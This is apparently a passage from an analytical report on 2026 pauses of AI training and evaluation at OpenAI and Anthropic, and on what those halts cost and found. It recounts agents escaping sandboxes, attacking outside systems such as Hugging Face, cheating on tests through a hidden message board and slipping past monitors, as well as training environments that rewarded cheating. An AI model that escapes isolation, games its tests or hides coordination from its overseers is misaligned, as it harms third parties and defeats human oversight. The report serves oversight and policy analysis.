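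Training was mostly reversible, but agents that escape can do lasting harm to other people's systems, as they did at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had the strongest reason to stop the runs that could reach other computers, as it did right after the break-in. The longer pause in reinforcement learning is easier to justify as time for repairs than as time to wait for more information, though OpenAI found a month later that the repairs were incomplete.

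### OpenAI's September pause

In September a research model that was supposed to be cut off from the internet reached a public chatbot during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the model asked for the capital of France and, after getting the right answer, sent 18 more questions, most of which contained clues to its task. This did little harm in itself, but OpenAI had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model had no internet access.

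News reports disagree about the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. Business Standard and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) give 20 September, which is the date in OpenAI's own incident report. The later date also fits the length of the pause. OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune reported, and counting back 11 days gives 20 September. (NDTV published a syndicated story, which may simply have lost a zero.)

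OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered this one, the stop came about two hours late. A delay that long might allow serious harm if a model were breaking into a company's systems, though a model only looking for trivia answers couldn't do much in that time.

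OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models because the same gap might exist elsewhere. It said the pause would end once staff had confirmed that they had closed the gap and had then tested the defences further by attacking them.

In testing, OpenAI's own agents found ways out, some of which led to the live internet. The company fixed the flaws before it resumed training without internet access. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

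Of the 2026 halts, this one fits the theory best. Agents in other runs could have used the same weaknesses to do things on outside systems that OpenAI couldn't reverse, and the findings changed the terms on which training resumed. OpenAI could have searched for weaknesses without stopping its training, but agents in live runs might have found them first. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research found further flaws, so the evidence was still incomplete.

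The losses were 11 days of work on the most capable models and one entire training run. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, although its training had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The interim halt became permanent for that run. OpenAI announced this while the wider pause was still in force, so the loss of the model was part of its response to the incident, not a result of waiting for evidence. The 11 days were lost to the halt itself and cannot be recovered.

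### Anthropic's stops

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network. The same day, it found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the real internet and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified all three break-ins.

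This was a halt on suspicion in the strict sense, and the investigators settled the main question within a day. The halt prevented further break-ins while they read the records, but it didn't produce the evidence, which the records already contained.

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, another 10,000 runs would have had roughly a 19% chance of causing at least one more. The true chance depends on which tests Anthropic would have run, because all three incidents involved one outside partner whose test machines had an open internet connection. Once Anthropic knew about that connection, it could have halted only that partner's tests, but it didn't yet know whether other environments had similar faults.

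Anthropic soon restarted its internal evaluations but kept the external ones on unreleased models paused for longer. It had resumed those by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the stop lasted less than six weeks. Outside testers now have to check that an environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and watch each run as it happens. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a human.

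The main loss was safety testing. Developers use cyber evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it, so halting the evaluations to avoid their risks also stops developers from gathering that evidence. If a developer released a model while the tests were paused, the halt could leave the public less safe. A halt on evaluations should therefore also delay any release that depends on them.

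Fixing the test environments couldn't show why the models had behaved as they did. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it had deliberately been given internet access, so poorly isolated test environments weren't the only problem. In its later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target this behaviour, including an exercise that a model can't solve by permitted means.

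Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Models train in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments while it built a version of the new classifier for them. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

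Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what effect they had. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The experiment allowed learning by doing without an irreversible step, and a halt alone could not have produced the same learning. Anthropic cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour.

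The company had already made smaller stops that year. In February it saw signs of cheating in a training run, went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated three days of training. This shows that a developer can undo training with little lost work if it catches the problem early.

In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating or broken tasks. Some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. By its own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the earliest of the three break-ins dates from April. A halt is therefore likely to find problems only in the areas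 people check.

### The halts compared

| Activity stopped | Suspicion | Length | Finding | Loss | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Users could get round the safeguards | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 or more for Mythos 5 | Weaker models could do the same | Use of both models, and more false alarms since | Fable 5 with a new classifier |
| OpenAI's training of models for release (August) | Agents might break out again | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Isolation and monitoring needed strengthening | Research time, and about 20% extra computing for monitoring | With stricter isolation and monitoring |
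| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use (September) | Other runs might have the same gap | 11 days | More ways out to the internet | Research time, and one abandoned model | Without internet access |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Claude might have reached real systems | Under six weeks for outside tests | Three break-ins | Time for safety testing | With new rules for testers |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Training might reward harmful behaviour | Several weeks, longer for some | Flawed environments can teach it | Training time | With a new classifier, and not yet in full |

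None of these activities resumed unchanged. In the worked case the developer either resumes the run as it was or abandons it, but in practice developers usually repaired something. This makes a halt more valuable. If a breaching run could be repaired for 30 and then earn the usual 100, a halt with a conclusive investigation would be worth

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (100 - 30) = 97$$

This is 7 more than it would be if the developer had to abandon the run. But a developer can't repair a fault before somebody finds it, so the quality of the search still matters.

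The losses from the 2026 halts are hard to separate from the losses from resuming safely. Eleven days of training cannot be recovered, but the monitoring, extra isolation and false alarms would have been just as burdensome if the developers had adopted the same safeguards without halting. Counting those burdens against the halts would exaggerate the losses from stopping. The government's order is a harder case because Anthropic might not have built the new classifier so soon without it.

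### Limits of the evidence

Most of what is known about these halts comes from the companies that made them. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked when its two-week pause had begun. Anthropic has described the length of its training pause only as "several weeks". Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how far the two pauses overlapped or whether either company gained on the other. Neither has published a monetary figure for its losses.

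Both companies also had reasons to present themselves well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that they were preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had recently asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of this request.

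Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought serious preventive controls were still missing. He said this in early September, and OpenAI's next incident supports his view.

A second limit is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. The closest comparison is OpenAI's conduct that spring. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been using a hidden message board to swap ideas for cheating on cybersecurity tests, and eventually escaped to the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later the agents broke out again without anyone noticing, and staff shut them down only after the break-in at another company.

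A halt after the first escape, when suspicion was already strong and the possible harm hard to undo, might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would have had to last until staff understood how the agents had got out, and the September search took about a week and a half even after two months of work on the defences. But one case can't show how often escapes lead to serious harm when nobody halts, and people are more likely to hear about the escapes that do.

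Nobody has ordered an interim halt under an agreed international prohibition. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own work, read their own records and decided for themselves when to resume. Under a treaty, one state might suspect a developer in another, and the developer's government might dispute the evidence or refuse to hand over the records.

The Fable 5 order came closest to a halt on an uncooperative developer, since an outside authority imposed it despite Anthropic's disagreement. But Anthropic was in the same country as that authority, complied within hours, and worked with the government on the review. The 2026 halts therefore give some idea of how long it takes to examine a suspect system with its owner's cooperation, but almost no idea of how long it would take without it.
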